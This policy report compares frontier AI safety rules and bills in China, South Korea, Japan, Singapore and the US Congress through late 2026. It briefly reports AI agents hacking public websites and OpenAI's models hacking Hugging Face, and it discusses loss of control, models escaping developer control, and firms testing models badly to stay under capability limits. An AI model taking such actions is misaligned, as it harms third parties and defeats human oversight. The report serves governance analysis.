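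The main addition in version 3.0 is a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The new version also keeps the principle of preventing loss of control and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new systems under supervision. It identifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about the new version. That goes further than version 2.0, which recommended only better assessment of such models.

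The most detailed Chinese text on frontier risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that a model should not cross. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. These lines resemble the EU code's risk tiers, but the framework is not a government document and no regulator enforces it.

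Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests models for frontier risks. Headlines in its *AI Safety in China* suggest that the results are getting worse. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Some Chinese companies have added safeguards that the registration standards do not require. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still well above the 33 percent its predecessor scored. Filtering training data, which the framework recommends for weapons knowledge, may have a limited effect on skills that a model can also learn from ordinary material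 such as computer code.

### Whether registration makes the standards binding

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has good reason to follow a recommended standard, even though it is formally voluntary, because the company needs to register and the regulator can use the standard to judge its application. A company that fails to register could lose access to the whole Chinese consumer market, which for a large developer would cost far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. TC260-003 itself refers to "the basic safety requirements that providers must follow".

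The framework has no formal role in the registration assessment. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in the 华侨网 interview that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a standard for judging companies, and that companies that follow it may earn more trust from customers. Geopolitechs describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding laws.

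Registration may not give these texts the force of law. Companies can assess themselves, and TC260-003 lets them report that they do not meet some requirements. CSET, which published a translation of the 2025 standard, found it unclear how far regulators could enforce the stricter measures, given intense competition between Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release new models.

Registration also covers only services for the public, so a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research has nothing to register. Unlike the Chinese standards, California's SB 53 sets no pass rates, but it requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally.

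The argument that the content tests are binding is therefore much stronger than the same argument for the framework. A regulator can reject a chatbot for refusing 21 harmless questions when the limit is 15. It would be harder to reject one for inadequate "one-click control" when no standard specifies how quickly the control must work or what it must stop. TC260 could change this without a new law by writing a test for human control and adding it to the assessment that companies submit for registration. It has moved quickly before, publishing a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the first framework four months after the framework came out. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were in effect.

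## Safeguards listed in South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea requires developers of the most powerful AI models to manage those models' risks, while Japan and Singapore only recommend safeguards. All three governments are mainly trying to promote AI and make people comfortable using it, and catastrophic risk takes up a small part of their texts.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act in January 2025, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Of its 46 articles, 17 are in a chapter on developing AI technology and industry, which includes support for startups, data centers and research institutes (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Only Article 32 deals specifically with the safety of the most powerful models. The purpose clause, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025),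 mentions human rights, quality of life and national competitiveness, but not disasters.

Much of the rest of the law is closer to consumer protection. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and label deepfakes. They have further duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used in areas such as health care, hiring, loans and transport.

Article 32 applies to a model only if it meets three conditions, listed in BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). BSA is a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The conditions are:

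- training used at least 10^26 FLOPs in total;
- the developer built the AI with the most advanced technology;
- the AI poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The Korean threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, like California's. Some English accounts, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, give it as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take about 100 billion H100 chips to reach.

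### From the act to the decree

The act left the computing threshold to a presidential decree. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) summarizes the act as covering any AI system trained with more computing than "a certain standard". The Ministry of Science and ICT published its draft of the decree for consultation in September 2025. The draft set the standard at 10^26 and left further criteria to a ministerial notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

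The ministry then said it would finalize the decree largely as drafted, as MLex reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The president signed it on January 21, 2026, the day before the act took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026). The decree itself now includes the other two conditions, which make the scope narrower than a computing threshold alone would. A developer whose model passed 10^26 operations can still argue that the model is no longer the most advanced, or that its risks are not widespread.

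The Korean government believed that no existing model met the standard when the act took effect, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. This is plausible for Korean models, since the law firm Daeryun wrote in January 2026 that the language models of major domestic companies were below the threshold. It is more surprising for foreign models, since the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. If that estimate is right, only the other two conditions could have kept Grok 4 outside Article 32. The ministry may also not have known how much computing the model used, because developers rarely publish their totals.

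South Korea's law covers foreign developers if their AI affects users in the country. Developers above certain limits, such as a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative.

### What a Korean developer must do

A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. The ministry's non-binding guidelines, described in Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, add most of the detail.

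To identify risks, a developer should draw on research, past incidents and red-teaming, and look for misuse, security weaknesses, ordinary errors and bias. People from several disciplines who are independent of the development, business and marketing teams should then assess the risks. SB 53 does not require this independence. Larger risks should require approval at a higher level. After adding safeguards, the developer should repeat the assessment to see whether the safeguards worked.

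The guidelines also set a timetable:

| Task | When |
|---|---|
| File documents on risk management and incident response | Within three months of determining that the model is covered |
| File again after a change that increases risk, or after finding a new risk | Within one month |
| Update the record of identified risks | Every quarter |
| Report a safety incident | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
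| Report on the initial response | Within 7 days |
| Report on the outcome | Within 15 days |

The first deadline runs from the developer's own decision about whether the model is covered, so a developer that is slow to decide gets longer to file.

The ministry has been working on a notice that would make much of this binding. An earlier version gave companies seven days to report serious incidents, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The draft that BSA commented on in August 2026 shortened this to 24 hours and required the same two later reports as the guidelines. In California, most of the changes legislators made to reporting rules relaxed them.

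### Fine-tuning and incidents under the draft notice

Under the draft notice, a company that "substantially" modifies a model and thereby brings it within Article 32 takes on all the duties. Fine-tuning counts toward the computing total. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and another fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the change is substantial and the model meets the other two conditions, the second company has to manage risks across the model's whole life, while the first has no duties under Article 32. SB 1047 would have covered the second company only if it had used at least six times as much computing for fine-tuning.

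BSA objects that the second company can't see the original training data or test results, so it would struggle to assess risks that come from the original training. BSA asks the ministry to limit such a company's duties to the risks its own changes create. That would be fairer, but it would leave nobody responsible under Article 32 for the original training unless the ministry also gave the first company some duties.

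BSA also asks the ministry to define "substantial modification", which the draft leaves undefined. According to Eichen, the existing guidelines do give examples, such as retraining at least a third of a model's parameters or fine-tuning that changes its risk profile.

The draft defines an incident as a case in which a risk "is actually realized", or serious harm to public safety arises, because of an AI malfunction "or a similar cause". Risks include possible harm to fundamental rights, which under Korea's constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation. BSA worries that companies would have to report minor errors, and that some would assess fewer risks so that they had fewer incidents to report.

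The definition of a reportable incident is broad for everyday harms but may miss a serious security breach. If an intruder copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, nothing would have malfunctioned and nobody would have been hurt, so the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. If the intruder then used the model in an attack that killed a hospital patient, the developer would have to decide whether theft is "a similar cause". If it is, the report would be due within 24 hours, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

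### A small fine and a long grace period

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. It applies to a developer that ignores an order to suspend or correct a violation, according to VentureSquare's *The Basic AI Act*. A developer that never assessed its model would therefore first receive an order, and would be fined only if it disobeyed. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about 50 times as high.

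The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until January 22, 2027 at the earliest. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government would not carry out investigations during that period either, and might extend it. Digital Today described an exception for extreme cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations. Eichen points out that the ministry can still issue corrective orders.

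The rules may change before then. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group to review the act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether computing power is still the right test and whether the duties should apply to models or to the products built on them. BSA has asked the ministry to delay the notice until the group finishes.

Article 32 requires an incident response system, which is a fixed measure, and risk reduction, which is closer to a duty of care. It does not mention security for model weights, a shutdown capability or outside evaluation. The guidelines are recommendations, though a notice could make parts of them binding.

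The Korean guidelines recommend shutdown measures for high-impact AI, including even a modest model that helps a bank decide on loans. Developers of these systems should build in an emergency stop, and the companies that use them should be able to pause or disable them. The rules for the most powerful models don't mention an emergency stop.

### Japan's act and the Hiroshima reports

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025. The act is mostly about research, investment and adoption, and it created a strategy headquarters chaired by the prime minister. It also tells businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the act sets no penalty for ignoring the advice. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan AI Regulation Is Now Statutory* sums up the approach as "no fines,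 no bans, no mandates", though "no mandates" is slightly too strong given the instruction to cooperate.

Japan lists safeguards for advanced models in its AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024. Its later AI act contains no such list. Most of the guidelines are for ordinary companies and cover topics such as privacy, fairness and transparency. For developers of advanced AI systems, they add the actions in the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct.

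The Hiroshima code is the part of the Japanese system that deals with catastrophic risk. It recommends that developers use both their own staff and independent outsiders to test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and self-replication. It also recommends protecting model weights, including against insiders, monitoring models after release, and sharing information about incidents. A shutdown capability is not among its recommendations. A company can decide for itself whether its systems are advanced enough for the code to apply.

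The G7 added a reporting process to encourage companies to follow the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched it in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first reports came out that April, from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Japanese firms such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank.

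The OECD analyzed 20 of these reports later in 2025. Companies described technical tests, simulated attacks and consultation with outsiders, and some used AI tools to help with the testing. Labeling of AI-generated content was less advanced, and mostly the largest firms used tools such as watermarks. The reports show which practices are common but give little reliable evidence of how well companies carry them out.

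The questionnaire resembles SB 53's list of framework topics, but the Hiroshima process, unlike SB 53, has no penalty for a company that stops doing what it reported.

### Singapore's model frameworks

Singapore has no general AI law. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes voluntary model frameworks for companies. The framework for generative AI came out in May 2024 and covers nine areas: accountability, data, development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance, safety research, and AI for the public good.

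Some of the safeguards also appear in other texts, including filters on a model's input and output, third-party testing, and ways for outsiders to report flaws. The framework also suggests that developers disclose basic safety information in a standard form, similar to food labels. It acknowledges that governments may need to know more about advanced models with national security implications, and that policymakers could set a threshold for extra oversight, but it doesn't propose one.

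The framework for agentic AI followed in January 2026. It is written mainly for organizations that use agents, and its safeguards are more practical:

- giving an agent access only to the tools and data it needs;
- giving each agent an identity, so that people can trace what it did;
- requiring human approval before actions that are risky or hard to undo;
- testing agents before use, introducing them gradually and monitoring them;
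- having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

A company whose agent pays invoices could let it pay bills of up to $5,000 on its own and have a manager approve larger ones. This would limit the damage from a mistake or a hacked agent. It would do little to stop a model from helping a customer design a weapon, because no single action would stand out the way an unusual payment does.

Both frameworks consist of recommendations, mostly for making AI reliable enough for businesses and the public to trust. Some of the same controls would also help contain a more dangerous model.

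### A developer that skips one test

Suppose an American company sells access to its new model in all three countries. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model is among the most capable in the world. The company tests the model's hacking ability but does not test whether it can help with biological weapons, because it decides that would take too long.

In South Korea, the company has probably broken the law because it has not properly assessed an obvious risk to life. Its filing should show that a test is missing, and the ministry could order the company to run it. Once the grace period ends, ignoring the order would cost about $20,000, which might be less than the cost of the test. A large developer would probably still comply, because it could lose Korean customers in a public dispute with the government.

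In Japan, the company has departed from guidelines that call for such tests. Officials could ask it to explain and advise it to improve. If it takes part in the Hiroshima process, it could truthfully report that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and readers might not notice that one test was missing. In Singapore, the company has only fallen short of a voluntary framework, which recommends safety testing but does not require a test for biological weapons.

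## Safeguards in proposed US federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed safeguards for frontier AI since 2023, but as of December 5, 2026, none of their bills had become law. The early proposals listed a few safeguards and would have required companies to get a license. The main bills of mid-2026 took their disclosure rules from the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which they would have overridden. The newest proposals leave states free to require more, and the strictest would let a federal regulator decide which safeguards companies need.

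### Licensing proposals, 2023 to 2025

Licensing powerful AI models was taken seriously as an idea in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated it. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short framework for a law. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, a developer would have needed programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework did not set standards for these programs, and the senators never turned all of it into a bill.

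In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower framework. It covered only models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and only the dangers of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. A developer would have had to notify the government before training such a model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft, and get a license before release. The license could have limited how widely the developer shared the model. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to know who their customers were, as under SB 1047.

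The same senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, put much of this into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which they introduced in December 2024. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review developers' safeguards against the same kinds of danger. It lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate.

Hawley and Blumenthal followed their earlier proposal with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them, and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark for the tests. The department would use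 its findings to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

A year later, after AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, which has not passed. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### A national version of the state laws

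Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Most of its 269 pages concern jobs, research and cybersecurity, but the part on frontier models closely follows SB 53.

The draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the framework would have to cover danger thresholds, the security of model weights, and decisions about release and internal use. Incident-reporting deadlines would be the same as California's, but penalties would be heavier, at up to $1 million a day. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, including contractors, whom California's legislators had removed from SB 53's whistleblower protections.

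The draft's main addition was a stronger audit than the one in Illinois. An "independent verification organization" would check whether a developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The second check would help when a developer faithfully follows a weak framework, which an Illinois auditor can do little about.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, would license these organizations. It could revoke a license if an organization lost its independence or used obsolete methods. But the draft would also protect them from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. That might persuade more firms to enter a new and risky business, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

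The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, described CAISI's new role as "quasi-regulatory". The draft authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029.

The most opposed part of the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Besides the three frontier safety laws, these laws included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

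Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted. Some conservatives also disliked it, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

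OpenAI proposed a similar bargain that week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Companies would follow one set of rules instead of several. But if the federal rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them while the preemption lasted.

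### Export controls as a form of licensing

While Congress discussed disclosure, the government began to control releases directly. President Trump had signed an executive order in early June that called for voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not require licensing.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the government restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, so they are a powerful tool against an online service with users worldwide. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

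An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. The description is fair, since a company would now hesitate to release a powerful model against the government's wishes. But the government has not published a list of safeguards that would earn approval, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Developers therefore can't tell in advance what they have to do, and the public can't tell whether officials are treating companies equally.

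### The first FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It kept the safety frameworks, audits and incident reports but dropped the whistleblower protection and the sections on jobs and research. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's three tiers of duties.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
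|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, register, and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
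| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Keep a licensed verification organization to assess its safeguards continuously |

The bill's spending test partly closes a gap in the state laws. A startup with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on development would have only the lighter duties in California, but would count as large under this bill. A startup with no revenue would still be in the lowest tier, however much it had spent.

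A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue rules on the minimum requirements for frameworks. This is an important difference from SB 53, because the Under Secretary could turn a topic that a framework must cover into something closer to a fixed measure. For example, SB 53 lets a company describe almost any approach to protecting its weights, while the Under Secretary might require encryption and a limit on how many employees have access. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage by rule, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would probably have to act if smaller models became dangerous.

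The bill would also require more incident reports than the state laws do. Theft of model weights or a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face.

#### When the benefits outweigh the risk

A verification organization would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

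That standard could allow a lot of risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of enabling an attack that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, a twentieth of the benefits, so the model passes. Many people would still object to a 1 percent chance of such a disaster, particularly those who would share the danger but see little of the benefits. The result also depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well.

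An unfavorable assessment would not automatically stop a release. According to Trahan's summary, the only step the organization must take is to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". A serious danger that is not imminent might lead only to an unfavorable assessment.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could take effect without notice if the danger was too imminent to give notice first. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also appeal to the federal courts. The penalty for disobeying an order could be up to $10 million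 a day.

Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. The clause might have prevented the action against Anthropic in June, although officials could have argued that export controls serve a different purpose. It is also hard to reconcile with the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power.

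*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said the FRONTIER Act was still "a visibility bill at heart" but that the emergency power gave the government strong leverage over developers. This is a reasonable summary of the July text, under which developers would mostly have to show what they were doing and the government could intervene if the danger became extreme.

#### What the states could still do

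The July bill would preempt fewer state laws than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The summary does not mention an end date for the preemption, which would have expired after three years under the June draft.

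Read literally, the bill would have overridden much of SB 53 but left California free to pass several of the stricter measures it had given up in SB 1047. A requirement to be able to shut a model down, or to protect its weights, is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. Developers would no doubt have argued in court that such measures conflicted with the federal scheme.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, as saying it focused on "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it is pending, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

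### Talks on a duty of care in the Senate

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. By then, three senators were negotiating a bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to build their products in ways meant to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block certain models and would override state AI laws. The senators behind it had published no text and disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

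Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary enforce this duty before anyone was hurt, by demanding proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The developer would then have to explain its safeguards to a regulator, much as signatories to the EU code do in their model reports.

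In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for further measures. They urged that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, that independent audits be mandatory, and that states be free to add their own rules.

Quick action was unlikely. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week election recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with six companies.

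### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers and their models, and it would override the state frontier safety laws. It differs mainly in how much power it gives the government.

The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

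The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

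The difference between the two proposals matters most in an emergency. Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model can guide a novice through releasing a dangerous pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model that day and defend the decision afterward. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to prepare a case first, and the model could stay available until a judge ruled.

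AI safety advocates attacked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collected several of their objections for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy:

- Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".
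- Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, argued that a bill overriding state laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. The draft never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

Bullock's objection is strong because developers would choose the evaluators, who would certify themselves. The requirement to go to court is easier to defend. Two of Anthropic's models had just been forced off the market without a prior court ruling, and a judge can protect a company from an official who acts on a grudge or a weak theory. But the FRONTIER Act protects companies too, through time limits, written reasons and a hearing, without making the government wait. It is also hard to see why a court should weigh only one side's harms.

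Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on company security and on handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company said the bill reflected proposals it had been advocating since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

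### Three proposals at the end of 2026

On November 19, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) outlined the SAFE AI Act, which they published as a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff (D-California) announced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table shows them alongside the July version of the FRONTIER Act and draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

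| Subject | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | Under Secretary of Commerce, but only minimum requirements for frameworks | Nobody; it has no binding federal safety standards | The regulator, at least through its decisions on approval | The government |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private organizations | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
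| Approval needed before release | No | No | Yes | No license, but the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Power to stop a model | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block dangerous models, with a separate emergency power |
| State law | Overrides state rules in three areas | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
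| Sponsors | Both parties | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |

The treatment of state law changed the most between July and December. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". The FRONTIER Act may have lost its Republican sponsor because of the change, at least for now. Obernolte has not put his name to the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him.

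MONITOR comes closest to the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024. Officials already influence when companies release their best models, and the bill would give that practice a legal basis. A company might prefer a formal license to an informal request from the Commerce Department, because a law can specify who decides and how to appeal.

SAFE goes furthest of the proposed federal bills. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Unlike private auditors, they would not depend on the developer for their next contract. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might benefit victims such as Hugging Face.

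Most of SAFE's requirements would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to meet them. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately. For the first year and a half, the government could therefore stop a dangerous model but would have few rules to prevent a company from building one.

All of these bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

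### Limits on how fast models improve

By late 2026, much of the debate was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. The federal proposals address it in very different ways.

The mildest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the revised FRONTIER Act adds self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

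SAFE would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limits on the resources they put into developing frontier models. For example, if the length of the tasks that a company's best model can complete doubles every four months, then after a year its best model can handle tasks eight times as long. A bound on capability growth that allowed one doubling every eight months would hold the increase to a factor of about 2.8.

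Such a bound depends on measuring capabilities accurately, and a company close to its limit would have a reason to test its models badly. The second kind of bound avoids this problem by restricting what goes into development, such as the computing power a company uses for research. Inspectors can check computing power more easily than capabilities, but a company that found better algorithms could improve its models quickly without using more of it. CAISI might therefore need both kinds of bound.

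It could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. For example, a rule might require a researcher to approve every change that an AI agent proposes to the training of the next model. That approval might not be "meaningful" if the researcher had too many changes to review. Someone who had to approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, which is not enough to understand most of them.

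The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI altogether instead of setting testing or security conditions for building it. It lists forbidden "precursor" traits, and Reason magazine argued in November that these would make some of today's AI illegal. The act would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

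Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. SAFE could have much the same effect if CAISI set its oversight requirements high enough, but the bill would leave that decision to CAISI.

### Letting a regulator choose the safeguards

The 2023 and 2024 proposals involved a regulator, but they also named safeguards a developer had to have, such as a testing program or protection against theft. SAFE would instead give a regulator broad power to decide what companies must do and to change those requirements later.

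A regulator with authority over the security of model weights could update the requirements without waiting for a new act of Congress. It could begin by requiring protection against criminal groups, then require protection against foreign intelligence services if models became more dangerous two years later. It could also ask experts which controls work and drop those that don't.

The disadvantage of leaving requirements to a regulator is that nobody can tell from the act how strict they will be. A regulator that can strengthen a requirement can usually also weaken it or never issue it. An administration that regarded catastrophic risk as a hoax could appoint officials who required very little. A safeguard written into the statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it, though officials might still not enforce it.

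The regulator would also need enough staff who understand frontier models, and it would have to compete with AI companies for them. To help with hiring, the June draft proposed letting CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the normal government scale. Without such staff, a licensing agency may delay safe models, approve dangerous ones, or rely on the companies to interpret the test results.

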